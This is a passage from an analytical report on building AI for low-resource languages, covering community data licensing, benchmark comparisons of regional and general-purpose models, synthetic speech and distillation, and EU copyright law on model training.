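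One reply is that the contributors to the Dholuo dataset decided only how to share that dataset, and other Dholuo speakers remain free to publish their own recordings under CC0. This is fair to individuals, but it weakens the licence, because a company can use those recordings instead. Community authority is easier to establish in smaller groups. SFU News' *FLAIR project at SFU harnesses AI to revive Indigenous languages* (2026) describes a project with four Indigenous communities in North America and Brazil, including the Makah Tribe in Washington State. Each community leads the language curriculum and will select its own recordings before the researchers train a model.

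Enforcement is the most serious practical problem. Once a company has trained a model on a recording, outsiders can seldom prove it from the model's output, and the company cannot easily remove what the model learned. A small language group would also have to sue a much richer company, possibly in another country, before a court could decide whether copyright law allows the training.

Supporters reply that much of the protection can come before the download. NOODL requires users in high-income countries to provide the agreed benefit first, and Mozilla Data Collective lets providers approve each request. Mozilla also lists watermarks and user-specific tags as safeguards, which could help trace a leak. These measures should work reasonably well with a company that cares about its reputation, but they do little about a copy that has already leaked. NOODL's creators also rely on outreach, hoping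 more developers will come to see benefit-sharing as normal.

### Whether inclusion is a gain, and who decides

Tavast thinks Estonia gains if Meta uses its language data for free, while Te Hiku thinks Māori speakers would lose even if a company paid for theirs. Their circumstances explain some of the difference. Estonian has a state, schools and newspapers behind it, so a mediocre chatbot is unlikely to change how people speak. Estonian officials worry more that software won't support the language and people will switch to English. Māori speakers are a minority in their own country, and many people are learning the language after earlier generations lost it. A popular product with poor pronunciation could teach those learners to mispronounce words.

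This part of the disagreement depends on how well and how cheaply general-purpose models can handle a language, which native speakers would have to test. If the models do well, the case for inclusion becomes stronger. If they produce text like the machine-written articles on Greenlandic Wikipedia, a community has good reason to stay out. Better evidence would not settle the objection to foreign ownership, because some people would not want an outside company to control even an excellent Māori voice.

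The disagreement over who decides is harder to resolve. Each Common Voice volunteer decides whether to share their own recordings. In Estonia, officials decided how to share text that journalists and forum users had written. Te Hiku's licence treats the language as belonging to the group, so one speaker cannot give it away. Supporters of open data can accept a community's decision not to publish its archive, but will object if it tries to stop individuals from sharing recordings of their own voices. Supporters of community control worry that one person could hand over a story or song that belongs to many.

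Funders often decide the licence before either group has discussed it. Okorie told Tarkowski that funders typically require CC0, and she wants them to leave the choice to the people making the data. In workshops, she found that many language researchers were using open licences without fully understanding them. LINGUA Africa requires open licences from all its projects, five of which include Dholuo. The contributors who chose NOODL for their Dholuo recordings will therefore probably see other Dholuo data released on terms they did not want for their own.

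A community that is unsure whether to open its data has a reason to start with restrictions, because it can lift them later but cannot recall copies that developers have already made. Waiting also carries risks, especially for the smallest languages. Some of the languages that FLAIR's founders hope to help have five speakers left and none under 60, and a long debate over licensing could delay recording until no speakers are left.

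## Do regional models outperform general-purpose ones?

Regional models have beaten general-purpose ones in some comparisons, mostly in translation. However, the best-known win comes from a test that the model's own developer ran, and the broadest tests leave out most regional models. If local data matters as much as regional developers believe, their models should perform better in the languages they specialise in. If the large developers are catching up, any lead should be small, or limited to languages and tasks those developers have neglected.

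### 220,000 exam questions in 91 languages

*INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury et al., 2026) is the broadest of these tests. A team based mainly at the Swiss university EPFL gathered more than 220,000 questions in 91 languages, including 32 African languages and 14 from India. The questions come from exams in 86 countries, including school and university exams, professional certificates and local licences such as driving tests. Each has four possible answers. About 78% of the material had not appeared in public datasets, so models are less likely to have seen it in training.

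The team sorted the questions into four types.

| Type | How the answer depends on place | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Region-agnostic | it is the same everywhere | mathematics, physical laws |
| Region-conditional | it differs from place to place | speed limits, voting ages |
| Region-anchored | it is a widely documented fact about one place | major historical events, population figures |
| Region-embedded | it is a fact about one place, recorded mainly in local sources | traditional instruments, local historical figures |

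The region-embedded questions matter most for the regional developers' case, because a model trained largely on English text has had the least chance to learn their answers. The last two types are hard to tell apart, though. GPT-5.5 labelled the questions, and its labels matched those of human annotators about 80% of the time on a sample of 100. The two annotators agreed with each other 76% of the time.

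These are the percentages of correct answers when the models saw the questions in the original language, averaged over all languages.

| Model | All questions | Region-anchored | Region-embedded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 79.7 | 86.4 | 75.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 77.5 | 86.1 | 72.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 74.5 | 83.3 | 67.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 70.1 | 79.4 | 62.5 |
| Gemma 4-31B (open-weight) | 67.3 | 80.0 | 57.0 |
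| Llama 3.1-70B (open-weight) | 54.5 | 65.4 | 45.3 |
| Apertus-70B (open-weight) | 38.5 | 45.1 | 32.2 |

Random guessing would score 25%. Assuming each model guessed at random on the questions it could not answer, Gemini 3.5 Flash could answer about 73% of the questions without guessing, and Apertus-70B about 18%.

Apertus is a Swiss public project, but its score is weak evidence about models built outside the large companies. It aims at a very wide range of languages rather than one region, so it lacks the focus that is supposed to help regional developers. Its score is also a little odd, because the version with 8 billion parameters got 38.0%, almost the same as the one with 70 billion, while larger versions did clearly better in the Gemma, Llama and Qwen 3 families. The scoring software gives no marks when it cannot find an answer letter in a model's output, so some open models' scores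 may understate their knowledge. Bias against Apertus is unlikely, since Romanou also worked on it.

The team tested few regional models, and none from Sarvam, Sunbird AI or the SEA-LION project. The results therefore show how good a regional model has to be to outperform general-purpose ones, but not whether any is that good. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, so a regional model would now have to be better still.

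### Where general-purpose models lack local knowledge

On average, the four commercial models scored 14.5 points lower on region-embedded questions than on region-anchored ones, and the open-weight models scored 14.4 points lower. A model that correctly answers questions about a country's presidents and wars may therefore still be unreliable on its folk customs. Some drop is unsurprising, since obscure facts are harder for people too.

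Romanou and colleagues also identified "knowledge-dark" questions, on which 23 models together did no better than chance in both the original language and English. These made up 13.6% of the region-anchored and region-embedded questions. Among countries with many questions, Ghana had the highest share at 34.2%, followed by Nigeria at 30.0% and Ethiopia at 25.3%. Kenya, at 15.2%, was close to the average.

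These figures probably overstate the gaps in the best models' knowledge. Most of the 23 models are open-weight and much weaker than Gemini. A question could count as dark even if all four commercial models answered it correctly, because if the other 19 got it wrong, only 17% of the models would be right, which is below chance. Also, on about half of the dark questions from Ghana and Nigeria, the models did significantly worse than guessing. This can happen because the models tend towards the same wrong answer or because the answer key is wrong.

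The results for individual languages show how much a regional model could improve on general-purpose ones. Romanou and colleagues warn against using these results to rank a model's knowledge of different languages, because each country's exams cover different subjects at different levels.

| Language (source of questions) | Number of questions | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Best other model, if higher |
|---|---|---|---|
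| Gujarati (India) | 321 | 92.2% | – |
| Indonesian (Indonesia) | 11,045 | 87.2% | – |
| Telugu (India) | 11,237 | 83.5% | – |
| Dagbani (Ghana) | 1,160 | 56.0% | – |
| Ewe (Ghana) | 350 | 45.1% | – |
| Maithili (India) | 245 | 37.1% | Gemma 3-12B, 47.1% |
| Jju (Nigeria) | 599 | 29.5% | Mistral 7B, 34.4% |
| Oromo (Ethiopia) | 993 | 23.3% | Gemma 3-4B, 27.0% |

Another model beat Gemini in 36 of the 91 languages, though the difference was statistically significant in only eight. These wins are weak evidence of success for small developers. In Dutch, Turkish and Kannada, GPT-5.5 won by less than a point. In Oromo, both Gemini and the winner scored close to chance, so their order means little. A regional developer whose model got 60% on these Oromo questions would have a huge lead.

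Some low scores may reflect faulty questions. Gemini got only 31.7% in Galician, which is close to Portuguese and has state support in Spain. The model's Galician is unlikely to be so much worse than its Dagbani. Anyone planning to build a product around one of these gaps should first have native speakers check the questions.

### Translation in Uganda

Sunbird AI's Sunflower models are the clearest example of regional models beating general-purpose ones. In October 2025, Akera and colleagues tested them on material they had designed to resemble daily life in Uganda. They used a language model to write 100 English sentences across 20 categories, including bank transactions, farming advice and conversations with a doctor. Professional translators then translated each sentence into 31 Ugandan languages, for a total of 6,200 translation tasks across both directions.

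The table gives average chrF scores out of 100.

| Model | Into English | From English |
|---|---|---|
| Sunflower-32B | 43.5 | 35.7 |
| Sunflower-14B | 41.9 | 36.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40.8 | 30.1 |
| GPT-4o | 35.4 | 23.5 |
| Grok-3 | 34.7 | 24.7 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 30.8 | 23.7 |

The better Sunflower model led Gemini by 2.7 points when translating into English and by 6.5 points when translating from English. One would expect local data to matter more when translating from English, because writing a sentence in a language takes a fairly good command of it, while a few familiar words are often enough to infer a sentence's meaning.

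Sunflower's lead over Gemini depends on the measure. BLEU, another common score, counts matching words and phrases, while chrF counts matching short strings of characters. In translation from English, the better Sunflower model scored 7.9 on BLEU and Gemini scored 7.8. Many Ugandan languages build long words from many parts. BLEU treats a word as wrong if any part of it is wrong, while chrF gives credit for the rest. Sunflower seems to get closer to the right words without getting many more of them exactly right. Speakers of these languages would have to judge how much that helps a reader.

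One example from the study suggests that a regional model can do much better than a general-purpose one. When asked in Acholi how to apply for a passport in Uganda, Sunflower explained which offices to visit. ChatGPT recognised the language but misinterpreted the question as being about the distance in kilometres between two places called Lobo and Atwero. Sunflower's developers chose this example, and ChatGPT may do better now.

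Sunbird AI designed the test, ran it and built the winning models. The general-purpose models in the comparison were current or slightly old at the time, and GPT-4o had been out for more than a year. INCLUDE-2.0 does not show whether newer models would change the result, because it has no questions from Uganda and does not test translation.

CLEAR Global's *Lessons from advancing African language AI* notes that large multilingual translation models such as Meta's NLLB cover a growing number of African languages. But when Akera and colleagues considered NLLB for their comparison, it supported only four of the languages they needed, so in 2025 Sunflower still had an advantage simply because it covered the others.

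Sunflower did much worse on general knowledge. AfriMMLU is a set of questions on subjects such as science, history and mathematics, adapted from an English benchmark. On the three AfriMMLU languages that Sunflower supports (Luganda, Kinyarwanda and Swahili), Sunflower-32B averaged 41.7%, against 64.8% for GPT-4o. Sunbird AI took the GPT-4o score from another study. In Swahili the gap was 28 points. Sunflower might therefore suit a Ugandan clinic that needs a leaflet translated, but it would be a poor choice for writing the medical advice.

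### Indian and Southeast Asian languages

*INDICPARAM* (Maheshwari, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) found much larger gaps in the knowledge of general-purpose models than the INCLUDE-2.0 results for India suggest. It used 13,207 questions from the 2012 to 2018 papers of a national exam that Indian graduates take to qualify for PhD places and university teaching posts. The questions are from exam papers on language and literature in 11 languages, with an additional set that mixes Sanskrit and English.

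Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest of 20 models, with an average of 58%. GPT-5 scored 45%, DeepSeek-V3.2 43.1% and Claude Haiku 4.5 42.7%. Bodo, spoken by about 1.5 million people in north-east India, was among the hardest languages. Gemini scored 48.1% in Bodo, GPT-5 31.6% and Claude Haiku 28.1%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

Six languages appear in both benchmarks, and some have very different results in each. On IndicParam, Gemini 2.5 Flash got 51.7% in Gujarati and 52.0% in Nepali. On INCLUDE-2.0, Gemini 3.5 Flash got 92.2% and 90.5%. Some of the difference must come from the newer model, but a postgraduate exam on Gujarati literature is also harder than most school exams or a driving test. A model can have very good everyday Gujarati and still know little about Gujarati poets, so "good at Gujarati" means little without the level of the test. In Maithili, the older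 Gemini scored higher, with 54.0% on IndicParam against the newer one's 37.1% on INCLUDE-2.0. This is one more reason to have native speakers check the questions.

IndicParam tested 20 models, none of them Indian, even though BharatGen, one of the organisations behind the benchmark, has released an Indian model. The results therefore show where general-purpose models fell short in 2025, but not whether any Indian model already did better.

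Neither IndicParam nor INCLUDE-2.0 includes Sarvam. The best evidence for its models is that their tokeniser makes a chat service in Odia several times cheaper to run. Lower costs can win customers even if the answers are no better, but they don't show that Sarvam's local text has given its models more knowledge of India than Gemini has. A 92% score in Gujarati also leaves little room for improvement on ordinary exam questions.

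SEA-LION has a similar problem. Akera and colleagues say that its fourth version, with 27 billion parameters, is competitive with much larger models, but they give no scores. The project's developers report that their training produced large gains in Tamil and Burmese. Those gains show that the training worked, but not that SEA-LION beats the best commercial models. On the Indonesian questions in INCLUDE-2.0, even a perfect regional model would lead Gemini 3.5 Flash by only 13 points. Burmese, Khmer and Lao would be a better test of SEA-LION's value, but INCLUDE-2.0 covers none of them.

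### Models built in the region

Zhang and colleagues' comparison of models built in a region with models from elsewhere offers some support for the regional case. They asked each model questions about local culture in both English and the local language.

The reported differences are in log-odds, a scale on which equal steps mean smaller changes in percentage near 0% and 100% than near 50%. The table converts them to percentages for a hypothetical model that answers 60% of the questions correctly in English.

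| Language of the questions | Score in that language if built in the region | Score in that language if built elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese (models from China) | 81% | 67% |
| Arabic (models from the United Arab Emirates) | 77% | 57% |
| French (models from France) | 75% | 69% |

When asked about Arab culture, the two models from the Emirates did much better in Arabic than in English, while models from elsewhere did slightly worse in Arabic. Local training seems to have helped.

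However, these figures compare each model only with itself. A model that scores 40% in English and 55% in Arabic has a large home-language advantage, but it is still worse in Arabic than a model that scores 80% in both. The groups are also small, with six models from China, two from the Emirates and three from France. The Chinese models come from developers such as Alibaba, which is not a small regional company. Chinese also has plenty of data, so its result is weak evidence about a low-resource language such as Bodo.

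Zhang and colleagues also tested five smaller models that developers had adapted to one language: two for Greek and one each for Polish, Persian and Arabic. All five answered local questions better in their own language than in English, whereas general models on average did about equally well in both languages or somewhat worse in the local one. The researchers then removed the effect of general fluency to see whether adaptation had improved the models' access to local knowledge. They found an improvement in Greek and Polish, but the adapted Persian and Arabic models did slightly worse on this measure than the general ones. The researchers suggest that adaptation mainly improved these two models' command of the language.

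So a developer can spend its data budget on making a model more fluent without adding much knowledge of the country. Other developers may also have done the same work already. The four commercial models in the study, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered most of the cultural questions better in the local language than in English.

### African models without a direct comparison

AfirkaLLM may eventually provide a better test, because it will cover 40 African languages with documented data. The first part of a four-part series, from October 2026, describes the data but gives no scores for trained models. The Data Science for Social Impact lab has promised the results of its training experiments in the second part. The lab has evidence that specialised tools beat general-purpose models at identifying African languages, but that task requires no knowledge of Africa beyond what its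 languages look like.

Researchers linked to the same lab have also trained a family of models for only Setswana and English. *Pula* (Brown and Marivate, 2025) describes how they used newly available data and efficient fine-tuning methods. A small team can check the models' output closely in two languages, which would be difficult in 40.

Other African developers are training models from scratch instead of adapting a foreign one. *Vambo AI Releases MORENA, a 1.5B Open-Weight Model Trained From Scratch* (Whitehead, 2026) describes a South African start-up's model for 12 African languages. A developer that trains from scratch can choose its own tokeniser and knows what went into the model, but gives up what a larger base model has already learned. InkubaLM, an earlier 0.4-billion-parameter model for five African languages, illustrates the risk. It scored 24.0% on the three AfriMMLU languages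 in the Sunflower study, no better than guessing. MORENA is almost four times as large, but still very small compared with the models that do well on these tests.

Regional models may be worth building even if they perform worse than Gemini. A school with a slow or expensive connection cannot rely on a model in an American data centre, so it has to choose among models that run locally. NileAGI, a group interested in models that run on affordable local hardware, tested eight compact open models on 2,569 Swahili school questions. A regional developer could offer the best Swahili model that runs on a cheap laptop, even if larger models are better at Swahili.

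### Separating data, size and the base model

A regional model can outperform a general-purpose one because of its data, its size or the model it started from. Sunbird AI published scores for Qwen 3-32B, the model that Sunflower-32B started from. Comparing the two is a fairly clean test of the effect of data, because they have the same size and design.

| Test | Qwen 3-32B | Sunflower-32B |
|---|---|---|
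| Translation, both directions (chrF) | 19.2 | 40.0 |
| AfriMMLU, three languages | 28.2% | 41.7% |

The added training more than doubled the translation score. It combined freely available text with Sunbird AI's own material and included training on translation tasks. The comparison therefore shows that local training works, but not how much of the gain came from data that rivals lack.

Most of that gain only closed the gap with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which averaged about 35.5 over the two directions. Qwen started roughly 16 points behind Gemini, and Sunflower gained almost 21, so it finished four or five points ahead. If Google had trained Gemini on the same text, Gemini would have started from a much higher score and might well have finished above Sunflower. That would hurt a company hoping to protect its lead but benefit speakers of Acholi.

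Model size matters more for knowledge than for fluency. The smaller Sunflower model was slightly better than the larger one at translating from English, but scored six points lower on AfriMMLU. Maheshwari and colleagues found the same tendency across the 20 models on IndicParam, where model size had a correlation of 0.91 with accuracy on factual questions and 0.73 with accuracy on questions about grammar and usage. Since regional developers usually work with smaller models, they will find it easier to compete on language than on facts.

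Larger models do not always score higher. In INCLUDE-2.0, the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 scored 55.6%, slightly more than the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. NileAGI reports that size alone cannot explain its Swahili ranking. Romanou and colleagues found no reliable evidence that larger open-weight models have a smaller gap between English and other languages. Larger models tend to do better in both, so speakers of smaller languages still get worse service.

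The choice of base model can matter as much as a long data project. These are scores from INCLUDE-2.0 for three of Google's open-weight models.

| Model | All questions | Region-embedded |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3-4B | 45.1% | 36.1% |
| Gemma 3-27B | 59.9% | 46.9% |
| Gemma 4-31B | 67.3% | 57.0% |

The third model is only slightly larger than the second, but it is a generation newer and scored ten points higher on region-embedded questions. A regional developer that replaced its old base model with the new one might have gained most of those ten points without collecting any more text. Its competitors could switch just as quickly, so newer base models improve regional models without giving any one of them an edge.

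Open-weight models also have a language handicap that commercial models have largely overcome. On place-specific questions, all four commercial models did better in the original language than in English, by 4.3 to 9.7 points, while 18 of the 20 open-weight models did better in English. Poor translation may have made the English versions harder, since GPT-5.5 produced them without full human checking, but it cannot explain the contrast because both groups answered the same versions. A regional developer that adapts an open model therefore has to use part of its data to teach fluency that Google's models already have.

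*AfriqueLLM* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) observes that open models lag furthest behind commercial ones in African languages, and that further training on local text often does little for harder skills such as mathematical reasoning. It attributes this partly to what the text contains. News and Bible translations include few worked algebra problems, so training a model on ten times as much news would probably not make it better at algebra.

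The IndicParam results suggest that related languages can sometimes make up for missing text. One large web collection contains 934 million words of Gujarati and only 0.6 million of Dogri, but Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 54.2% in Dogri and 51.7% in Gujarati. The Dogri exam may have been easier, but Dogri is also related to Hindi and uses the same script, so the model could use what it learned from Hindi text. A regional developer's data is likely to be worth more for a language with no such relative.

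### Speech recognition

The effect of local data is easier to see in speech recognition, because researchers often test the same model before and after training it on local recordings. In 2026 tests by Diack and colleagues, this training more than halved Whisper's average word error rate across 19 African languages. The model's size and design stayed the same, so the improvement must have come from the recordings and transcripts.

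The same tests show that a developer's results depend heavily on the base model as well as the data. After both models were trained on the same Amharic recordings, Whisper's error rate was still more than twice that of Google's Gemma 3n.

A hospital in Addis Ababa couldn't use either comparison to decide whether to buy from a local company or from Google, because neither includes a finished product from either supplier. A useful comparison would test a local company's finished product against the best commercial services on new recordings, including telephone calls and conversations that mix languages.

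Customers notice delay as well as accuracy. *South African Voice AI Stumbles on Local Accents, Latency and Languages* (Whitehead, 2026) lists delay among the local complaints. A caller may prefer a system that replies at once with a few mistakes to one that leaves long silences. Word error rate does not measure delay, which a regional company may be able to reduce by running a small model close to its customers.

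### What would settle the question

The case for local data is strongest in speech recognition and in translation into languages that general-purpose models barely cover. It is weak for general knowledge and reasoning, where general-purpose models are far ahead, and for school-level questions in languages such as Gujarati and Indonesian. General-purpose models are weaker on knowledge specific to a region, but there is no evidence from these tests that regional models do better.

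A good test would compare three versions of one open-weight model: one with no extra training, one trained on all the openly available text in the language, and one trained on that text plus the developer's exclusive data. The difference in scores between the second and third would show what the exclusive data adds. All three would also be tested against the strongest current general-purpose models on the same questions. If the third version beat the second but scored below Gemini, the exclusive data would be useful but wouldn't give its owner an edge.

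The questions should be new, and native speakers should write them. The test should include written answers as well as multiple choice, because a model that can pick the right name from a list may be unable to explain who the person was. Other speakers could then rate the written answers without knowing which model produced them. Each model should also be tested with web search. Akera and colleagues report encouraging early results from adding search to Sunflower, and search could give a general-purpose model many of the facts it lacks, if those facts are online.

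This would not be expensive by the standards of AI research. INCLUDE-2.0 paid $0.65 per question to contributors of 801 to 1,200 questions, plus small bonuses for awkward source documents and for covering a range of subjects. Including bonuses, 1,000 questions would cost at most $770 at that rate, or less than $8,000 for 1,000 in each of ten languages. New questions would cost more, since the INCLUDE-2.0 contributors collected existing ones, and raters would also need to be paid. With 1,000 questions in a language, a difference of about five points between two models would be unlikely to arise by chance. Sunflower's lead over Gemini was roughly that size, though on a different scale, so a much smaller test could easily miss a similar advantage.

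Someone other than the competing developers should run the test and repeat it when new models come out. General-purpose models improve every few months, while a regional developer may take a year to collect another thousand hours of speech. A regional model's lead that lasts through two or three general-purpose releases would be far better evidence of an edge than a single win over outdated models.

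## Can rivals obtain equivalent data another way?

A developer whose data clearly improves its product can still lose its lead if a competitor finds a substitute. The competitor needs enough data to make its own product as good, but not the same recordings or documents, and it may need less data if it starts from a better model. It can generate the data with a model, pay people to produce it, or take it from public sources.

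### Synthetic speech in Hausa, Chichewa and Dholuo

DeRenzi and colleagues tested how far generated speech can replace recordings. Their method has three steps.

1. A large language model writes sentences in the target language. The team asked for simple sentences of 5 to 15 words on 34 themes, and native speakers rated samples from several models.
2. Text-to-speech software reads the sentences aloud. The team trained this software on recordings of the Bible.
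3. Developers fine-tune a speech recogniser on a mixture of real and synthetic speech, then test it on real recordings.

The team estimates that generating synthetic speech costs less than 1% as much as recording people. If recordings cost $100 to $150 per hour of speech, 500 synthetic hours would cost under $750. The estimate leaves out fixed costs, such as developing the voice software.

The main experiment was in Hausa. The table gives word error rates on three sets of real recordings, using the better of two synthetic voices.

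| Training data | FLEURS | NaijaVoices | Common Voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 real hours | 26.9% | 22.5% | 17.9% |
| 250 real + 250 synthetic | 26.2% | 22.9% | 18.7% |
| 250 real | 27.8% | 23.0% | 19.0% |
| 100 real + 400 synthetic | 28.6% | 24.6% | 18.0% |
| 100 real | 30.2% | 24.1% | 19.5% |

The mixture of 250 real and 250 synthetic hours roughly matched 500 real hours, but 250 real hours alone did nearly as well. Averaged over the three test sets, adding 250 synthetic hours removed about 0.7 errors per hundred words, and adding 250 real hours removed about 0.8. The match is therefore due in large part to diminishing returns from extra data, which also appeared in Kinyarwanda. The benefit also depends on the recogniser, since synthetic speech consistently made results worse when the team fine-tuned Meta's Massively Multilingual Speech model instead.

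Synthetic speech would be most useful in languages with very few recordings, but the gains there were modest. Adding 68 synthetic hours to 34 real hours of Chichewa cut the error rate from 35.4% to 33.4% on one test set and from 19.8% to 18.5% on another, a relative improvement of about 6% (rounded up to 6.5% in the paper's summary). With 136 synthetic hours, most of the gain on the first set disappeared and the error rate on the second was higher than with no synthetic speech, but the gains returned at 307 hours. A developer would therefore have to try several amounts.

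The team had only 19 hours of real Dholuo speech. Adding an equal amount of synthetic speech reduced the error rate on Common Voice from 30.7% to 28.8% but didn't help on FLEURS, and larger amounts did no better on either test set.

All the synthetic voices were male, because only men read in the Bible recordings. The Hausa recognisers still made slightly fewer errors with women than with men, but their training also included at least 100 hours of real speech. The Chichewa test sets did not allow this comparison, and neither did the Dholuo ones, in which every speaker was a woman, so it is unclear whether the male voices made recognisers in those languages worse with women.

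### A small model for under $50

Text is cheaper still to generate. *Kakugo* (Devine, Sanni and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the University of Edinburgh that builds a small chat model for a language given only the language's name. It uses distillation, in which a small "student" model learns from the output of a larger "teacher". The teacher is OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 120B, and the student is an IBM model with about 3 billion parameters.

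The teacher model generates questions in the target language in three ways. It expands a short list of topics, describes situations in which someone might ask for help, and writes tasks about web pages in the language. It then answers the questions. It also translates up to 15,000 English conversations. This produces 34,000 to 50,000 training examples per language.

Generating 50 million tokens at $0.60 per million costs $30, and five hours of training at $1.30 an hour costs $6.50. The total of $36.50 leaves some room for failed runs within the team's stated upper limit of $50.

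Devine and colleagues built models for 54 languages and studied 14 of them in detail. These scores are averages across those 14, or the subset that each test covers.

| Test | Student before training | Student after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 41.8% | 48.8% |
| General knowledge | 33.7% | 35.3% |
| Sorting texts by topic | 66.5% | 74.9% |
| Translation into English (chrF++) | 37.6 | 44.9 |
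| Translation from English (chrF++) | 20.0 | 30.7 |

The student model became much better at writing the languages but learned few new facts. It improved most in the languages it had handled badly before training. In Telugu, which it already handled fairly well, training improved only one of the five scores.

Te Hiku Media refused to sell its Māori recordings to large technology companies. The Edinburgh team made a Māori chat model without them. The model's score for translation from English rose from 11.3 to 36.7, but it answered only 35% of reading questions correctly, compared with 25% for guessing. It also works only in text, so it cannot replace Te Hiku's speech archive. Devine and colleagues acknowledge that some communities may see models built without their participation as a form of digital colonialism, and advise working with speakers where possible.

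Distillation also creates a risk for regional developers. If a company builds the best Acholi model from exclusive recordings and then releases it, a rival can train its own model on the released model's outputs. The rival then gets some of what the model learned from the recordings without having access to them. Terms of service can forbid this, but a company that sells access to its model may struggle to tell a rival's questions from a customer's.

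### What a model cannot generate

Both methods need a model that can already use the language. Devine and colleagues say their method would produce nothing useful for Kalamang, the Papuan language from the grammar-book experiments. They chose 40 of their 54 languages partly because each had at least 50,000 documents in a large web collection, far more than thousands of other languages have.

DeRenzi and colleagues ran into this limit when they asked GPT-4o for Kanuri sentences and it wrote good Hausa. Ten native Kanuri speakers rated the sentences out of seven for readability. Seven gave averages of 1.4 or lower, but two gave 6.6 or higher, apparently because they judged how natural the text was and overlooked that it was in the wrong language. A company that hired only those two could have spent its budget generating thousands of hours of Hausa mislabelled as Kanuri. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on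 5,000 Kanuri sentence pairs made the sentences slightly worse.

Even in a language it handles well, a model can supply only what it has learned. It can't supply a local pronunciation that nobody has recorded. If its training data lacked some region-embedded knowledge, it may generate a plausible but made-up answer. Distillation might pass a little such knowledge from teacher to student, but Devine and colleagues did not test for this, and they warn that their data may carry "translationese", the stiff style of translated text, and foreign cultural norms.

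A synthetic voice reading a sentence doesn't hesitate, interrupt itself or switch into French partway through. Diarra and colleagues argue that such speech is too regular and that a system trained mostly on it will struggle with real people, though they accept that it can help as a supplement. Varied text is also harder to generate than large amounts of text. Only 37% of the 700,000 Chichewa sentences that DeRenzi and colleagues got from one version of Claude were unique.

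Errors can also build up, as they do with machine-translated Wikipedia pages. If a language model uses a wrong Dholuo word, a speech recogniser trained on its sentences learns the word as correct and may write it into transcripts that train the next model. In the severe form, called "model collapse", models trained on too much generated data lose quality over successive rounds. Regular checks by native speakers would catch many of these errors, but paying the speakers would use up part of the saving.

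Generating synthetic data works best in languages where general-purpose models are already strongest. It is therefore a serious threat to the value of exclusive data in Hausa or Swahili, but much less of one in Kanuri.

### Recording everything again

A rival that can't generate the data can pay for new recordings, and cost alone is unlikely to keep a large company out. A 500-hour dataset of read speech would cost between $50,000 and about $172,500. Meta, with an AI budget of $60 billion a year, spends the higher amount every 90 seconds. Transcribing 500 hours of spontaneous Bambara would add $180,000, even if the company paid transcribers $10 an hour.

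Recruiting people who can write a low-resource language takes time, whatever the budget. RobotsMali's ten Bambara transcribers were scattered, with a third outside the Bamako region and one in Equatorial Guinea. They learned the software in two hours, so the scarce skill was writing the language. A second project would have to recruit from the same small group, though it could offer them more money. A regional company working in such a language may protect its lead better by keeping its transcribers than by restricting access to its recordings.

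Trust is also slow to build, as the Kenyan recording project showed. Google and Meta rely on local partners to build it, but a community can still refuse to take part, however much money it is offered, as Te Hiku did.

Archives raise a different difficulty, because a few owners control them. *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (De la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2024) describes how a team assembled one for Norwegian. The National Library of Norway had scanned almost every book in Norwegian and around 85% of the country's newspapers, and publishers must by law deposit copies with it. Yet the library still needed separate agreements for paywalled articles and poorly scanned material, with organisations including the public broadcaster NRK, the channel TV 2 and two newspaper groups. After the team reported its results, some rights-holders demanded a new interpretation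 of their agreements, and the team had to leave about a billion words of newspapers out of the version it released. A foreign company without the library's legal position or government backing could expect harder negotiations.

Even if a regional developer pays a broadcaster for exclusive use of its archive, a general-purpose company can outbid it when the contract ends.

Usage data, the record of what customers say to a product and how they correct it, is the hardest to buy because a company collects it from its own customers. General-purpose chatbots presumably already receive a lot of Hausa, but few conversations between nurses and patients in a Kano clinic. A regional developer that supplies the clinic can use those conversations only if patients consent and its contract lets it keep the recordings. If the clinic owns the recordings, it can give them to the next supplier.

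### What the law protects

Public sources are the cheapest substitute, and the law gives a developer less protection against rivals using them than many data holders expect.

| Protection | What it covers | What a rival may still do |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright and related rights | the wording of a text; recordings and broadcasts | use the facts, and in some places train on the material |
| EU database right | substantial parts of a collection that took substantial investment to gather, check or present | assemble the same material independently |
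| Trade secret law | valuable information that the holder takes reasonable steps to keep secret | produce equivalent data independently |
| Contract | whatever the parties agree | anything the contract forbids, if the rival never signed it |

The database right normally lasts 15 years. It protects only makers based in the EU, so a Ugandan company could not rely on it. The EU's Court of Justice has held that the investment must go into gathering existing material rather than creating new material. A company that collects old radio recordings therefore has a better claim than one that pays people to record new sentences.

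#### European Union

EU law defines text and data mining broadly enough to include almost any automated analysis. Article 4 of the 2019 copyright directive lets anyone with lawful access to material, including a commercial company, copy it for this purpose. This exception covers the database right as well as copyright. Rights-holders can opt out by expressly reserving their rights, and for online material the reservation has to be machine-readable.

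The Court of Justice is considering generative AI for the first time, in a case brought by Like Company, a Hungarian publisher that sued Google over the use of its news articles in Gemini. On 3 November 2026 Maciej Szpunar, an Advocate General who advises the court, proposed an answer in the *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026). The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026) summarises it. In Szpunar's view, the exception generally permits training a language model on protected works. Cornelißen (2026), in *EuGH-Gutachten*, notes that developers still may not use obviously illegal sources such as pirate sites.

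The opinion doesn't bind the judges, who have yet to rule. Szpunar also considers the training questions hypothetical, because nothing shows that Google trained Gemini on this publisher's articles, and calls some of the opinion's views on training provisional.

The rest of the opinion matters more for region-embedded knowledge. Gemini can also look up an article and use it to answer a question. Szpunar thinks this may infringe the publisher's rights if the chatbot bypasses a paywall, or if its answer reuses the article's wording so recognisably that readers no longer need the original. But the right protects wording, not facts. If the court agrees, a chatbot could read a Basque newspaper's free report on a village festival and explain the festival in its own words. A regional developer that trained on the same newspaper would have no exclusive claim to that knowledge.

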